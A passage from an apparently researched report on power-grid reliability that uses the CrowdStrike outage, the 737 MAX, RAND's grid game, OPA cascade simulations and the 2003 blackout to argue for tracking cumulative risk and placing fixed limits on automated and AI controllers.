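5. On customers' computers, the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

The validator worked as designed, but it relied on the same mistaken definition as the rules it checked. Running the new file on one ordinary test computer would probably have exposed the fault, because the crash came the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine activity. CrowdStrike had run such a test when it introduced the rule type, but did not repeat it for each new rule. Microsoft's certification could not have caught the fault either, because Microsoft had tested the program with the files that existed at the time.

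The fault reached so many computers because CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers had little control over when they arrived. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing each time they started, so staff often had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says more than 97% of Windows machines with its software were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The remaining gap of about 1% is close to the normal weekly variation.

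TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the outage affected more than 8 million computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran essential services. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* names airlines, banks and healthcare as affected sectors. Delta Air Lines told US financial regulators that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. In England, the National Health Service reported disruption at most general practices, which depended on an affected system for appointments and patient records.

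### What staged release can and cannot catch

CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release and then sends it to successively larger groups of computers, called rings. After each step the company waits and collects data. If computers crash or false alarms rise sharply, it withdraws the rule. Customers can also choose where and when they install these updates.

If the CrowdStrike update had first gone to 0.1% of the affected machines, about 8,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. Staged release works best for faults like this one, which appear almost immediately. The report came out 18 days after the failure, so it describes new procedures but contains no evidence of how well they work.

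A grid company could use the same method for relay software or a trained voltage controller, starting with a few substations. But many faults in these systems appear only during a disturbance. Suppose disturbances severe enough to reveal a fault occur at random, on average once every 60 days. A one-week trial would have only an 11% chance of including one, and a 60-day trial a 63% chance. Engineers could improve the odds of finding a fault by testing the new software on recordings of past disturbances.

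Small trials can also miss effects that depend on how many controllers are running. A thousand controllers that respond too strongly to a change in voltage could make the voltage oscillate, even if ten of them might do no harm. The company would therefore need to simulate the full rollout as well as watch the first ring.

### Two different failures

| | 737 MAX | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | A flight-control function, over several revisions | One file of detection rules |
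| What the review covered | Changed parts and the parts they affected | New rules, compared with a definition file |
| What it missed | The new effect of an unchanged sensor | A mismatch between the definition and the program |
| How the harm spread | One aircraft at a time, after a sensor failed | Millions of computers within 78 minutes |
| Proposed or adopted remedy | Assess changes at the level of the whole aircraft | Test every file and release it in stages |

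With the 737 MAX, Boeing and the FAA did not properly reassess how MCAS interacted with the sensor and the crew as its design changed. The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure that came from a single change. The remedy for one would have done little to prevent the other. The MAX had carried passengers for about 17 months before the first crash, so a trial with a few aircraft would probably not have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike could have found its fault by testing the update on one computer, without studying its effects on computers worldwide.

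### What a grid company can use

Examining "areas affecting a change" also works well for electricity grids. Suppose a substation sensor's readings only appear on an operator's screen. If a new controller starts to switch equipment based on those readings, the sensor's errors become more dangerous even though the sensor has not changed. A reviewer should therefore trace what the controller depends on as well as what it affects. For the switching model, those dependencies would include the breaker readings and relay settings in its grid data.

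Like the retrained switching model, MCAS needed to be compared with a fixed version. For Revision E, that version was Revision C, the last one Boeing had analysed in full. If a safety case assumes that an operator will reject bad advice within two minutes, the grid company should test that assumption with ordinary operators and all the alarms that the same fault would set off.

A whole-aircraft review is harder to copy for a grid. A regulator can ask an aircraft's manufacturer for the analysis, but a grid has many owners, and none of them could fully describe the grid.

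Aviation can also stop using an unsafe design. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months while airlines flew other aircraft. A control room could switch off an advisory tool within minutes and return to its older methods. But if a fault turned up in inverters supplying 3,000 megawatts at noon, disconnecting them all could itself cause a blackout. Restoring an earlier software version may be safer, if that version still suits the grid.

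Restarting a grid takes more than reinstalling software. After the CrowdStrike update, staff could repair most of the affected computers separately and in almost any order. Operators restarting a grid after a blackout first have to start the few power stations that can run without outside power, then use them to start others, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that generation and demand stay in balance. They need working computers and communications to do this, so an update that disabled those systems during a blackout would make the recovery much slower.

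## Simulations in which local improvements harm the whole grid

Researchers can repeat a simulation hundreds of times and change one thing, but they can't rerun the Iberian blackout with a few more reactors connected. Two groups have used simulated grids to study how an improvement in one place can make the whole grid perform worse. One group, at RAND, ran a game in which some players had abilities that AI might bring. The other simulated thousands of cascading failures on a growing grid with ordinary equipment. Neither simulation contained a trained AI model.

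### A game between generators and load aggregators

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted a game that Wang, Du and colleagues had published in 2020. It has two types of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which manage the demand of many customers, decide how much to consume. A generator's payoff is

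−(αP² + βP) − λ|D + L + C − G|

The first part is the cost of producing P megawatts, where α and β are constants. The second is a penalty for imbalance. D is demand outside the game, L is the power lost in the wires, C is what the aggregators consume and G is what the generators produce. λ is large enough that no player can ignore a mismatch. An aggregator's payoff has the same penalty, but a benefit from consumption replaces the production cost.

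RAND's measure of social welfare is the aggregators' total benefits minus the generators' costs and the penalty. Every player's payoff includes the full penalty, so when one player changes its action, welfare changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Game theorists call this a potential game. A player that always chose the best available action for itself could therefore never lower welfare.

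But the players do not always choose the best action. The probability that a player picks action a is

exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(b))

where u is the payoff and the sum runs over every action b that the player can consider. With a high T, the player nearly always takes the best action. With a low T, it explores more. Suppose T is 1, and every alternative is worth 5 units less than the best action. With four alternatives, the player makes a poor choice 2.6% of the time. With 100 alternatives, it does so 40% of the time, because many small probabilities add up. Very distant actions would usually be much worse than that and so much less likely, but a longer menu still gives a player more ways to go wrong.

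At each step, the simulation cuts some players off from the communication network at random and then picks one player to move. A player who is cut off keeps its previous action, and all the others wait.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI by four advantages, which they tested one at a time:

- Players with AI could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only actions close to their present one.
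- They got to move more often.
- They were half as likely to lose their network connection.
- They had a higher T, so they chose the best action more reliably.

The researchers gave each advantage to different numbers of players, typically one, three, six, ten or twelve of each type. They also gave it to generators alone or aggregators alone. For each setting, they ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps each.

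### What happened as more players adopted AI

Only the first advantage, the larger action space, caused harm. Welfare in these simulations tended to settle either near zero, its upper limit, or at about −4.5 million. Runs that fell from the upper limit sometimes recovered, but more often they settled at the lower level, and none that settled there recovered.

| Players who could consider every action | What happened to welfare |
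|---|---|
| None | Settled at about −970,000 and stayed there |
| One of each type | Rose slowly to about −15,000 |
| Six of one type only | Also rose slowly |
| A few of each type | Rose faster to about −16,000 and stayed fairly stable |
| Up to twelve of each type | Rose fastest, but more runs fell towards −4.5 million |

The paper describes the fourth row inconsistently, once as three adopters of each type and once as six. Either way, a few adopters improved the result, but many made it unstable. An observer who watched only the early adopters would have seen a clear improvement.

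When nobody could consider distant actions, the runs were stable but ended more than 60 times as far from zero as those with a few adopters. Players who can only take small steps may get stuck in a mediocre arrangement that one large move could improve. Whether stability is worth the worse result depends on how often the unrestricted runs collapse. Assuming the unrestricted runs that did not collapse ended near −16,000, restricting everyone would give a better average only if more than about 21% of all unrestricted runs fell to −4.5 million. Tapia and colleagues plot the runs but do not report that share.

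### Why players without AI acted as a buffer

A player with a small action space can make only small mistakes. In a hypothetical example, one player is a generator that can change its output by at most 10 megawatts per turn. If it moves the wrong way, one other player can make up the difference on the next turn. A generator without this limit might cut its output from 300 megawatts to 100, and players limited to 10-megawatt steps would then need 20 correct moves to replace the missing 200.

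Tapia and colleagues give three reasons why recovery from a large mistake is difficult. The next player to move may be of the wrong type, since a generator has limited ability to correct an aggregator's mistake. That player's limits may not allow a large enough correction. The player also chooses partly at random, so it may make things worse. The chance of another large mistake before the others have repaired the first increases with the share of players that have every option open.

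The researchers leave open how the buffer works. The players without AI may help mainly because their errors are small, or because their turns interrupt a series of large moves by others. A further simulation could distinguish between these explanations by letting these players make small errors but preventing them from correcting anyone else's.

RAND also describes the result in an article for general readers, which says that operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. The simulation does not model this confusion. Players without AI knew the payoffs of nearby actions as accurately as players with AI did, and they made the grid more stable.

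### What the game can show about AI and oversight

The large action space caused the harm, whether or not AI had enlarged it. In the original game, every player could already consider every action, and when Tapia and colleagues rebuilt that version, many of its runs also fell to −4.5 million. Spreading AI through the grid moved their modified game back towards the original one. The result applies to real AI only if AI lets operators take much larger steps than before and they sometimes choose badly among them. A tool that forecasts demand might not meet either condition.

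The tests of the other three advantages are also less reassuring than they look, because all players had small action spaces. The tests therefore could not show whether faster decisions would make outcomes worse when players could make large mistakes.

More basically, the good outcome that many adopters put at risk may exist only in RAND's replication of the game. Wang and colleagues and the RAND team both found a stable outcome far from zero, but only the RAND team reported the much better state near zero. The RAND team had no access to the original code and may have used different starting conditions or parameters.

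The study is a working paper that RAND circulates for informal comment, and it has not been formally peer reviewed. The researchers call their findings suggestive and expect that other decision-making algorithms might perform better.

Welfare in the game is also a poor measure of system-level risk. It combines costs, benefits and the balance of power, but the game doesn't simulate line overloads or relay trips. A run with welfare of −4.5 million represents an inefficient grid, which may or may not be close to a blackout. A real grid could have high welfare until it fails, because running lines close to their limits saves money.

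Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, or limiting AI to positions where a bad output could do little damage. The simulations support the second recommendation more directly, because no player in the game reviews another's action. Reviewing each change would be easy in this game and would work, at least against collapse. Payoff and welfare always rise and fall together, so rejecting every move that lowers the player's own payoff would prevent every fall in welfare. On a real grid, however, one company can save money with a change that raises the risk for everyone else, and a reviewer who looks only at that company's result would approve it.

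### A model of a grid that keeps growing

Carreras, Dobson, Newman and others developed OPA, a model that does include overloaded lines. It is named after the three institutions behind it: Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. Earlier studies of cascades mostly treated the grid as fixed. In *An Initial Complex Systems Analysis of the Risks of Blackouts*, Dobson, Newman and colleagues instead studied long series of blackouts, because how engineers respond to one blackout affects the next.

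Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, describe how the simulation works:

1. Average demand grows by 0.005%. With one round per day, this comes to about 1.8% a year. Demand at each location also varies at random.
2. Each line has a small chance of failing, which can start a cascade.
3. The software works out how the power stations should run so that no line exceeds its limit. It disconnects customers only where it has to.
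4. Lines that reached their limits in this calculation may then fail too. If any do, the software repeats step 3, until no more lines fail.
5. Engineers strengthen the grid. In the basic version, they raise the limits of the lines that failed in a blackout. They also add generation when the reserve gets too small.

The steps within a cascade take minutes or hours, while growth and upgrades take years. The fast and slow processes form a feedback loop. If the grid has too little capacity, frequent blackouts lead to upgrades. If it has plenty, upgrades stop until growing demand uses up the surplus. For example, if engineers raise a line's limit by 7% and demand grows by 2% a year, the line is as heavily loaded as before after about three and a half years.

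After many rounds, the share of blackouts of each size in the simulated grid stops changing, even though demand and capacity keep growing. Very large blackouts are rare, but far more common than they would be if lines failed independently. The developers suggest that real grids evolve towards such a state by themselves, a process physicists call self-organised criticality.

Ren and colleagues compare an upgraded line to a widened road. Congestion falls at first, but then traffic grows as drivers take advantage of the extra lane. A study that tested the widened road with the old traffic would correctly find an improvement, but it would be of little use for predicting congestion ten years later.

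### Fewer small blackouts, more large ones

Newman, Carreras and colleagues used the model to test ways of preventing blackouts in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*. One method kept overloaded lines in service unless a minimum number were overloaded at once. This represents operators who can deal with a few overloads but not many. Small blackouts became rarer, as intended, but large ones became more frequent. Other measures could reduce blackouts of every size while leaving the ratio of large to small ones about the same.

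The feedback loop explains the first result. When a small blackout reveals which lines are too weak, engineers strengthen them. If operators prevent the blackout, nobody strengthens the lines and demand keeps growing. More lines then run close to their limits at the same time, so a disturbance that the operators cannot contain can make more of them fail.

Later simulations show the same mechanism in reverse. In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system*, Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020) added sudden bursts of demand to the model. Blackouts became more frequent but smaller on average, and the average loading of the lines fell because each blackout led to upgrades.

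This trade-off would be hard to notice. Suppose a region has 20 small blackouts a year, each affecting 50,000 households, and one large blackout every 20 years that affects 10 million. A new measure halves the number of small blackouts but doubles the frequency of large ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Households affected by small blackouts, per year | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Households affected by large blackouts, yearly average | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
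| Total | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |

The average number of affected households stays the same, but the harm probably grows because a large blackout lasts longer and leaves fewer working hospitals and shops nearby. Yet there is a 61% chance that no large blackout happens in the first five years. In that case, operators would see half as many blackouts over that period and reasonably conclude that the measure worked.

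AI could have this effect if it helped operators deal with small overloads. If the switching model relieved the same line every evening, the records would no longer show the overloads that would have led planners to strengthen that line. Planners could still see the problem if they studied what the loading would be without the model's switching. In OPA's basic version, engineers react only to blackouts, so it exaggerates the danger for a company that plans ahead.

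### Upgrades under the N-1 criterion

Ren and colleagues simulated a grid whose engineers do plan ahead and compared it with one whose engineers strengthen lines only after blackouts. Both versions used a standard test network with 118 connection points, based on part of an old American grid. The engineers who planned ahead applied the N-1 criterion before each round. They simulated the loss of each of the ten lines whose failure would add the most load to the others, and strengthened any line that would overload. The researchers ran 50,000 rounds and based their statistics on the last 30,000, after the grid had settled.

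With the N-1 criterion, 11.4% of the rounds ended with some customers disconnected. Small blackouts were less frequent than in the grid that only reacted to blackouts, but large ones were about equally likely. On average, lines ran at a 41% smaller share of their limit, and the grid needed about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt it supplied. Much of that capacity was in the wrong places, since some lines ran at 10% of their limit and others at 95%.

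Making the criterion stricter had a similar effect. When the researchers simulated the loss of ten lines instead of one, there were far fewer small blackouts. Going from ten lines to fifty made blackouts less frequent still but hardly changed the distribution of their sizes. Assuming the cost of a blackout is proportional to the demand it disconnects, larger blackouts accounted for more than twice as much risk as smaller ones.

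This result is milder than that of the mitigation experiments, because large blackouts did not become more frequent. But it matters for per-change review, since the N-1 criterion is the main way reviewers account for the whole grid. In this model, years of upgrades that followed the criterion prevented mostly small blackouts. Planners who also want fewer large ones would have to test for them separately, for example by simulating the loss of several components at once.

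### A measure without the side effect

Carreras and colleagues found a measure that prevented small blackouts without making very large ones more likely. Their version of OPA simulated a grid with 400 connection points and 617 lines in five-minute steps instead of daily ones, so that demand could vary within each day. Without bursts of demand or any control, the simulated grid averaged 0.3 blackouts a day.

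They then added the bursts, together with smart devices that could postpone them. The devices postponed a burst when total demand was above a threshold and let it happen once demand had fallen below a second, lower threshold. Each postponed burst returned at a random time, because returning them all at once would have created a new peak. The devices were ordinary automation with fixed rules.

As long as the average burst was below about 8% of local demand, the devices kept blackouts about as rare as without bursts. Blackouts that overloaded only one or two lines disappeared. Medium-sized ones became slightly more common, but the largest did not. When the bursts were bigger, the devices still prevented some blackouts but moved many others into the night and early morning.

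Earlier controls that researchers tested in OPA could not move demand to quieter hours, and they made very large blackouts more common. The smart devices relieved the grid at its busiest times, while average line loading stayed almost the same. This contrast suggests that if small blackouts become rarer while lines run closer to their limits, a measure may be making a larger failure more likely.

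### How well OPA matches real grids

The evidence for OPA comes mostly from comparing its simulated blackouts with historical ones. *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph* (2025) reports that OPA and its variants are still widely used. It cites a study that modeled the western North American grid with 1,553 connection points and found that the statistics of the simulated failures closely matched those of real ones. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues later tested OPA on a much more detailed version of the same grid in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*.

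Critics doubt the explanation for the blackout statistics more than the statistics themselves. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examines 19 years of North American records, including 435 blackouts in the first 15 years, and questions whether self-organised criticality is the right way to understand them. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) likewise finds too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves in this way. It criticises the simpler model with 1,000 identical components described earlier even more strongly, as too stylised to explain how blackout sizes are distributed.

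Other simulations have produced a different pattern, with either very small or very large blackouts and few in between. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, tried to reconcile the two patterns and found that the result depends on how much overload a line can tolerate and on the rule for how overloaded lines fail. They got similar results from a model with much simpler physics. A model can therefore reproduce the sizes of past blackouts for the wrong reasons, so a good match does not confirm its predictions about a new safety measure.

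OPA calculates the flow of useful power but not voltage, and it also leaves out protection failures, human error and the timing of events within a cascade. It could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout, which, as *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) points out, was not mainly a cascade of overloaded lines. Ren and colleagues argue that a simple model of failures is good enough if the feedback from upgrades is realistic, much as an engineer can design a thermostat without modelling every draught, but they say others should test this. A model that covered voltage would also need rules for how engineers add reactive power equipment over the years.

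Records from real grids are unlikely to settle the question soon. In the invented example, the grid would have about four large blackouts in 40 years with the new measure, instead of two without it. But even if the measure had no effect on large blackouts, there would be a 14% chance of at least four in that time.

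## Monitoring risk across the whole system

Even a company that reviews every change well needs someone to track how far all the changes together have moved the grid. A workable scheme has five steps:

1. Choose a few quantities that show how close the whole grid is to failing.
2. Record every automated controller and every change to the grid.
3. Compare the present grid with a reference state, which is a fixed, dated description of it.
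4. Set a limit on the total change since that date.
5. Decide in advance who does what when the grid reaches the limit.

Grid operators already do most of the first step and parts of the second and fifth. Comparing the grid with a reference state and limiting the total change are still mostly proposals. Almost all the practical experience comes from ordinary automation, but the scheme would treat a trained AI model as one more controller.

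### Choosing what to measure

Four quantities would cover most of the grid failures described so far.

| Quantity | What a bad value warns of | Do operators track it? |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom after the worst single outage | Overloaded lines and cascades | Yes, by simulation every few minutes |
| Reactive power available within seconds, by region | Voltage that rises or falls too fast to correct | Partly |
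| Damping of oscillations | Swings that grow and disconnect equipment | Partly, where they have the instruments |
| Megawatts that depend on the same software | Many sites failing at once | Not routinely; this is a proposal |

In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) list tools for the first three among the critical systems control-room staff rely on. But they found few links between the tools, so staff have to read each one separately and draw their own conclusions. Staff also typically judged risk without any tool designed for it.

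Watching the wrong quantity can be falsely reassuring. Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that on the day of the Iberian blackout, Spain had more inertia (energy stored in spinning machines) than ENTSO-E recommends. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* points out that the problem was voltage, so an indicator for inertia alone would have shown nothing wrong before the collapse.

Spain's operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. Some plants deliver less than the rules require, so a useful reserve figure would count what each plant has recently delivered. The panel also wants Europe to amend the indicators it drew up after a 2024 incident in the south-east of the continent, so that they detect a weakened grid and the risk of rapid voltage changes. Power Magazine reports that the panel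 found the root causes of the two incidents remarkably similar, which suggests that one set of indicators could serve many countries.

Counting megawatts under the same software means adding up the capacity of all the sites that run it and comparing the total with the largest sudden loss the grid can withstand. In Texas, that limit was about 2,750 megawatts in 2022. If three companies each own 900 megawatts of solar plants with the same inverter software, the total is 2,700 megawatts, and one more plant of 100 megawatts would take it over the limit. None of the owners could see this from its own records. The count also needs some judgement, because products from different vendors can contain the same component.

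### The register and the reference state

The register would list each controller's location, owner, vendor, software version, settings and data source, along with how much power it can affect and how quickly. For a trained model, it should also identify the exact weights. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, would do this because retraining changes it even when the vendor keeps the same version number. Each change would get a dated entry stating its expected effect, which engineers could later compare with what happened.

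Parts of such a register already exist. North American companies record the software on their more important control systems, planners keep models of the plants they have studied, and New York's utilities are listing their uses of AI. But different offices and companies hold these records, and someone would have to combine them.

The reference state would be a saved model of the grid together with a few demanding situations, such as a hot, still afternoon or a windy night with little demand. Every month, engineers would run the same situations with the current equipment and software. If they compared only actual loadings, they could miss a loss of headroom during a mild summer. They should also run each situation without automated tools. In the example of the summer with a new substation layout, that run would have shown that the line's loading without the layout had risen from 110% to 116.6%.

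The reference state has to include the operating limits as well as the equipment. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout of August 2003 began, lowered its minimum operating voltages around Cleveland and Akron in 1999. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the company disclosed the new limits in filings to FERC, but nobody challenged them. On the day of the blackout, it was running the area with too little reactive power in reserve. NERC does not count this among the direct causes, but says the area could have suffered a voltage collapse if a nearby nuclear plant had also failed. A check against the 1999 limits would have passed low voltages that the earlier limits ruled out.

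### A cumulative limit for the twelve-change line

In the example of twelve approved changes, the line's loading after the worst outage starts at 70% of its rating, and each change raises the loading by 2.5% of its current value. Suppose the loading may rise at most 20% above the reference state, to 84% of the rating. After seven changes it is 83.2%, and the chance of an overload if the outage happens is still below 1 in 30,000. The eighth change would raise the loading to 85.3%, so that change goes to whole-system review.

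Even with the eighth change, the chance of an overload would be only about 1 in 3,600, so the limit gives planners time to strengthen the line, approve the change with conditions or reject it. Under the original rule, reviewers would not have rejected any change before the fifteenth.

A limit on the rise does not measure risk directly, though. If the line had started at 80%, a 20% limit on the rise would let it reach 96%, where the chance of an overload is about 20%. Companies would also need to set a minimum for the remaining headroom.

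They would also need a rule for resetting the reference state. If the company adopted 83.2% as its new starting point after the review, seven more changes would fit within a fresh 20% allowance and raise the line's loading to 98.9%. To prevent this, the company could reset the reference only after restoring the headroom, for example by strengthening the line. If it wanted to accept a higher loading, it would have to raise the limit openly and give its reasons.

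### What happens at the limit

A limit has little value if people start discussing what to do only when they reach it. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, propose that organisations give an AI system more autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, a control action chosen in advance and a named person or team to escalate to. Their paper is conceptual and reports no trial on a grid, but the same three items would suit limits on ordinary equipment. For example:

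| Signal | Action agreed in advance | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Line loading would rise more than 20% above the reference state | Hold changes that add load to the line until the whole-system review is complete | Regional planners |
| Fast reactive reserve falls below the regional minimum | Start another plant that can control voltage | The control-room operator |
| The damping ratio stays below 5% for ten minutes | Reduce power transfers, after checking the effect on voltage | The control rooms at both ends |
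| One software product reaches the largest loss the grid can withstand | Stop new installations and updates of that product | The regional operator |

A company could add an earlier warning. A warning at 15% above the reference state would reach planners with the sixth change, so they could begin the study before anyone had to wait for it.

North American operators must already have a plan for bringing the grid back within its limits when a real-time assessment finds a problem. A fixed response to slow drift would be new, and it would have to work across company borders, which was a weakness in the 2003 blackout. PJM knew by 3.48 p.m. that the Sammis-Star line might overload. But NERC found that PJM and MISO, the coordinator responsible for FirstEnergy, had no effective procedure for handling a problem that one of them saw in the other's area. The line tripped at about 4.06 p.m., and after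 that the cascade was difficult or impossible to stop.

### How synchronised measurements work

Operators can measure damping with phasor measurement units. These instruments record the size and timing of the voltage and current waves at a substation, typically 30 to 60 times a second, and stamp each reading with the time from a satellite clock. On a 50-hertz grid, one full wave lasts 20 milliseconds and counts as 360 degrees, so a clock error of one millisecond would shift the measured phase angle by 18 degrees.

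Such precision matters because the angle between the voltage waves at the two ends of a line shows how hard the line is working. If losses are ignored, the power it carries is

P = V₁V₂ sin δ / X

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, δ is the angle between them and X is the line's reactance, which limits the flow. Suppose two identical 400-kilovolt lines, each with a reactance of 30 ohms, together carry 800 megawatts. The angle is about 4.3 degrees. If one line trips and the other takes the whole flow, the angle doubles to about 8.6 degrees. An operator in the next region could see the change within a second, without waiting for a phone call.

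Fast readings also reveal oscillations that ordinary measurements distort. A control room that took one reading every four seconds would see a swing lasting 1.6 seconds, like those in the first Iberian episode, as a much slower one of about eight seconds. An instrument that reports 50 times a second takes 80 readings during each swing. Software can then estimate the damping ratio from the sizes of two successive peaks, A₁ and A₂:

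ζ ≈ ln(A₁/A₂) / 2π

If one peak of an oscillation is 100 megawatts and the next is 83, the damping ratio is about 3%, below the 5% that EPRI treats as good practice.

This works best for a free swing that fades after a disturbance. The first Iberian oscillation was forced, meaning something kept driving it, so its peaks would not have shown how well the rest of the grid damped swings. Operators have to find the source of a forced oscillation. The Iberian panel recommended more of these instruments to detect and locate oscillations and to trigger quick corrective action, according to Power Magazine. The instruments would also help investigators. NERC says the lack of synchronised recorders in the region made it very difficult to reconstruct the events of 2003.

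Phasor measurement units show only what the grid is doing now. They cannot show that a relay will disconnect a solar plant at 430 kilovolts, because the setting has no effect until the voltage reaches that level. They also don't measure what happens where companies haven't installed them, including on most rooftops with solar panels.

### How fast stability assessment works

Operators need simulation to find out what would happen after a fault. Stability software calculates the first seconds in steps of a few milliseconds. If each simulation takes 30 seconds, testing 1,000 faults would take more than eight hours on one processor and five minutes on 100.

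A trained AI model can assess a new situation in milliseconds. To build one, engineers run many thousands of simulations, then train the model to predict their results from the state of the grid. Operators could use it to choose which faults to simulate in full. In a hypothetical case, 10 of the 1,000 faults are dangerous, and the model flags 95% of the dangerous faults and 2% of the safe ones. It would flag about 30 faults in total, which the 100 processors could simulate in half a minute.

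But if its mistakes were independent, the AI model would have a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten dangerous faults. In practice, the mistakes would probably cluster in unusual situations that the training simulations did not cover. Operators could reduce this danger by running full simulations of some faults that the model classifies as safe.

A trained model also has the weaknesses of the simulations it learned from. For example, a simulation may keep a plant connected when the real plant would disconnect, or its list of faults may leave out failures of shared software.

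### Limits on what an AI system can do

A company can also limit the harm from a bad decision by restricting the actions the AI system can take. In RAND's game, players who could take only small steps made the simulated grid more stable. A company might let a switching model operate only certain substations, forbid it from opening more than three couplers at once, or require a person's approval for any action that moves more than 100 megawatts.

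Such limits should not depend on the AI system following instructions. Dai and colleagues point out that a written prompt is not an enforceable constraint, and that penalizing a model during training for breaking a rule does not guarantee that it will obey the rule. A separate program with fixed rules could check each command and block those outside the permitted range. This would be ordinary automation, which is easier to test than a trained model.

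Even if each controller is limited, their combined change can be large. Suppose each of thirty voltage controllers may change its reactive power by at most 20 megavars a minute. If they all make the same mistake, the total change could reach 600 megavars a minute. A shared limit of 200 megavars a minute would allow only ten of them to change at the maximum rate at once.

However, a shared limit could stop useful actions. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically during a single fault, which helped prevent a collapse. A strict limit might have blocked some of that switching. Engineers could allow larger actions when the voltage is already dangerous, as long as those actions move it back towards normal. They would need to simulate these exceptions carefully, because a faulty voltage reading could trigger them.

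For AI agents, reviewers should also examine whole sequences of actions, because steps that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together.

### How the monitoring failed in August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how a monitoring system, in this case ordinary automation rather than AI, can fail without anyone noticing. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs what FirstEnergy's staff could see after their alarm software stopped at about 2:14 p.m.

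The rest of the control system kept collecting measurements, so the screens did not look obviously broken. Some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines. At 2.32, the neighbouring utility AEP called about a line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. When the two servers that ran the alarm software failed, the system automatically paged the computer staff, who did not tell the operators.

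The computer staff restarted the main server at 3.08. Its diagnostic check showed all the expected programs running, so they thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarm software was still frozen. An operator first told them about the missing alarms at 3.42. By then, FirstEnergy had lost three major lines, and the grid had not met the N-1 criterion since the first loss, at 3.05.

Operators could not have predicted the three line failures from better loading data, because the lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they touched overgrown trees. NERC calls these common-mode failures because poor tree trimming caused all three. But after the first failure, a working N-1 simulation would have shown that the grid could not safely withstand certain further losses.

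MISO should have provided a second check, but its software had failed for a different reason. A state estimator combines measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, which the N-1 simulations then use. At 2.02, a line elsewhere in Ohio tripped. This had almost no effect on FirstEnergy's grid, but it contributed to the failure of MISO's estimator, which could no longer match its model to the measurements.

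MISO used another tool in the meantime, but its outage list came from a database that companies did not have to update in real time. With current information, the tool could have shown a possible overload by 3.10. At 3.36, MISO called FirstEnergy about a possible overload.

North American operators must now have a monitor on their alarm software, and it must not fail at the same time as that software. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives the example of a "heartbeat" program, which watches for a regular signal and raises a warning if the signal stops. But a signal that only confirms the program is running might have missed the fault at FirstEnergy, just as the server's diagnostic check did. A stronger test would send an artificial alarm through the whole system and check that it reaches the operator's screen.

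A lack of alarms can also be a warning. NERC says that on a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have arrived in the 90 minutes before the operators became suspicious. If 60 alarms normally arrived at random times over those 90 minutes, the chance of a given ten minutes passing without one would be about 0.1%. Real alarms come in clusters, so a company would have to use its own records to decide how long a gap should count as a warning.

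The scheme for tracking cumulative change would need similar tests. Once a month, engineers could add a large invented change to a copy of the register and check that the limit triggers a review. They could also test a trained stability model on faults already known to be dangerous.

### The cost of reviews and false alarms

Whole-system reviews take time, so a company would not want one for every small change. Suppose an ordinary review takes two working days and a whole-system review takes 20. Whole-system reviews for all twelve changes would take 240 days. With the cumulative limit, the first seven changes need only ordinary reviews, which take 14 days in total. If nobody restores the headroom, each of the other five needs a whole-system review, which brings the total to 114 days. Planners could save more time by studying those five together.

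Delay and unused capacity probably cost more than the engineers' time. A data centre might wait a year for a review that finds no danger. These costs are a good reason to set the limit by risk and to check less often on lines with plenty of headroom, but a total of the risk across the system is still needed.

False alarms are a more serious problem in the control room. If software checks four quantities in 50 regions every half hour, it makes 9,600 checks a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, operators would receive about ten false alarms a day, or 3,500 a year. If there were ten real problems a year, about one alarm in 350 would be real, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

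Operators already receive many alarms, and a major disturbance can produce hundreds or even thousands, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues. The task force reports that MISO missed alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers in 2003, partly because operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. Sending slow trends to planners would help. Line loading compared with the reference state and the number of megawatts controlled by the same software need a monthly report rather than an alarm. Low reactive reserve and poor damping need quick attention, so they should trigger alarms that state the agreed action.

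### Weak models and divided data

Every simulated quantity in the scheme is only as accurate as the grid model. NERC found after the 2003 blackout that some companies had never properly checked their models against measurements and field tests. Recent studies of data centres and solar plants have had the same problem, so a precise cumulative limit could give a false sense of accuracy.

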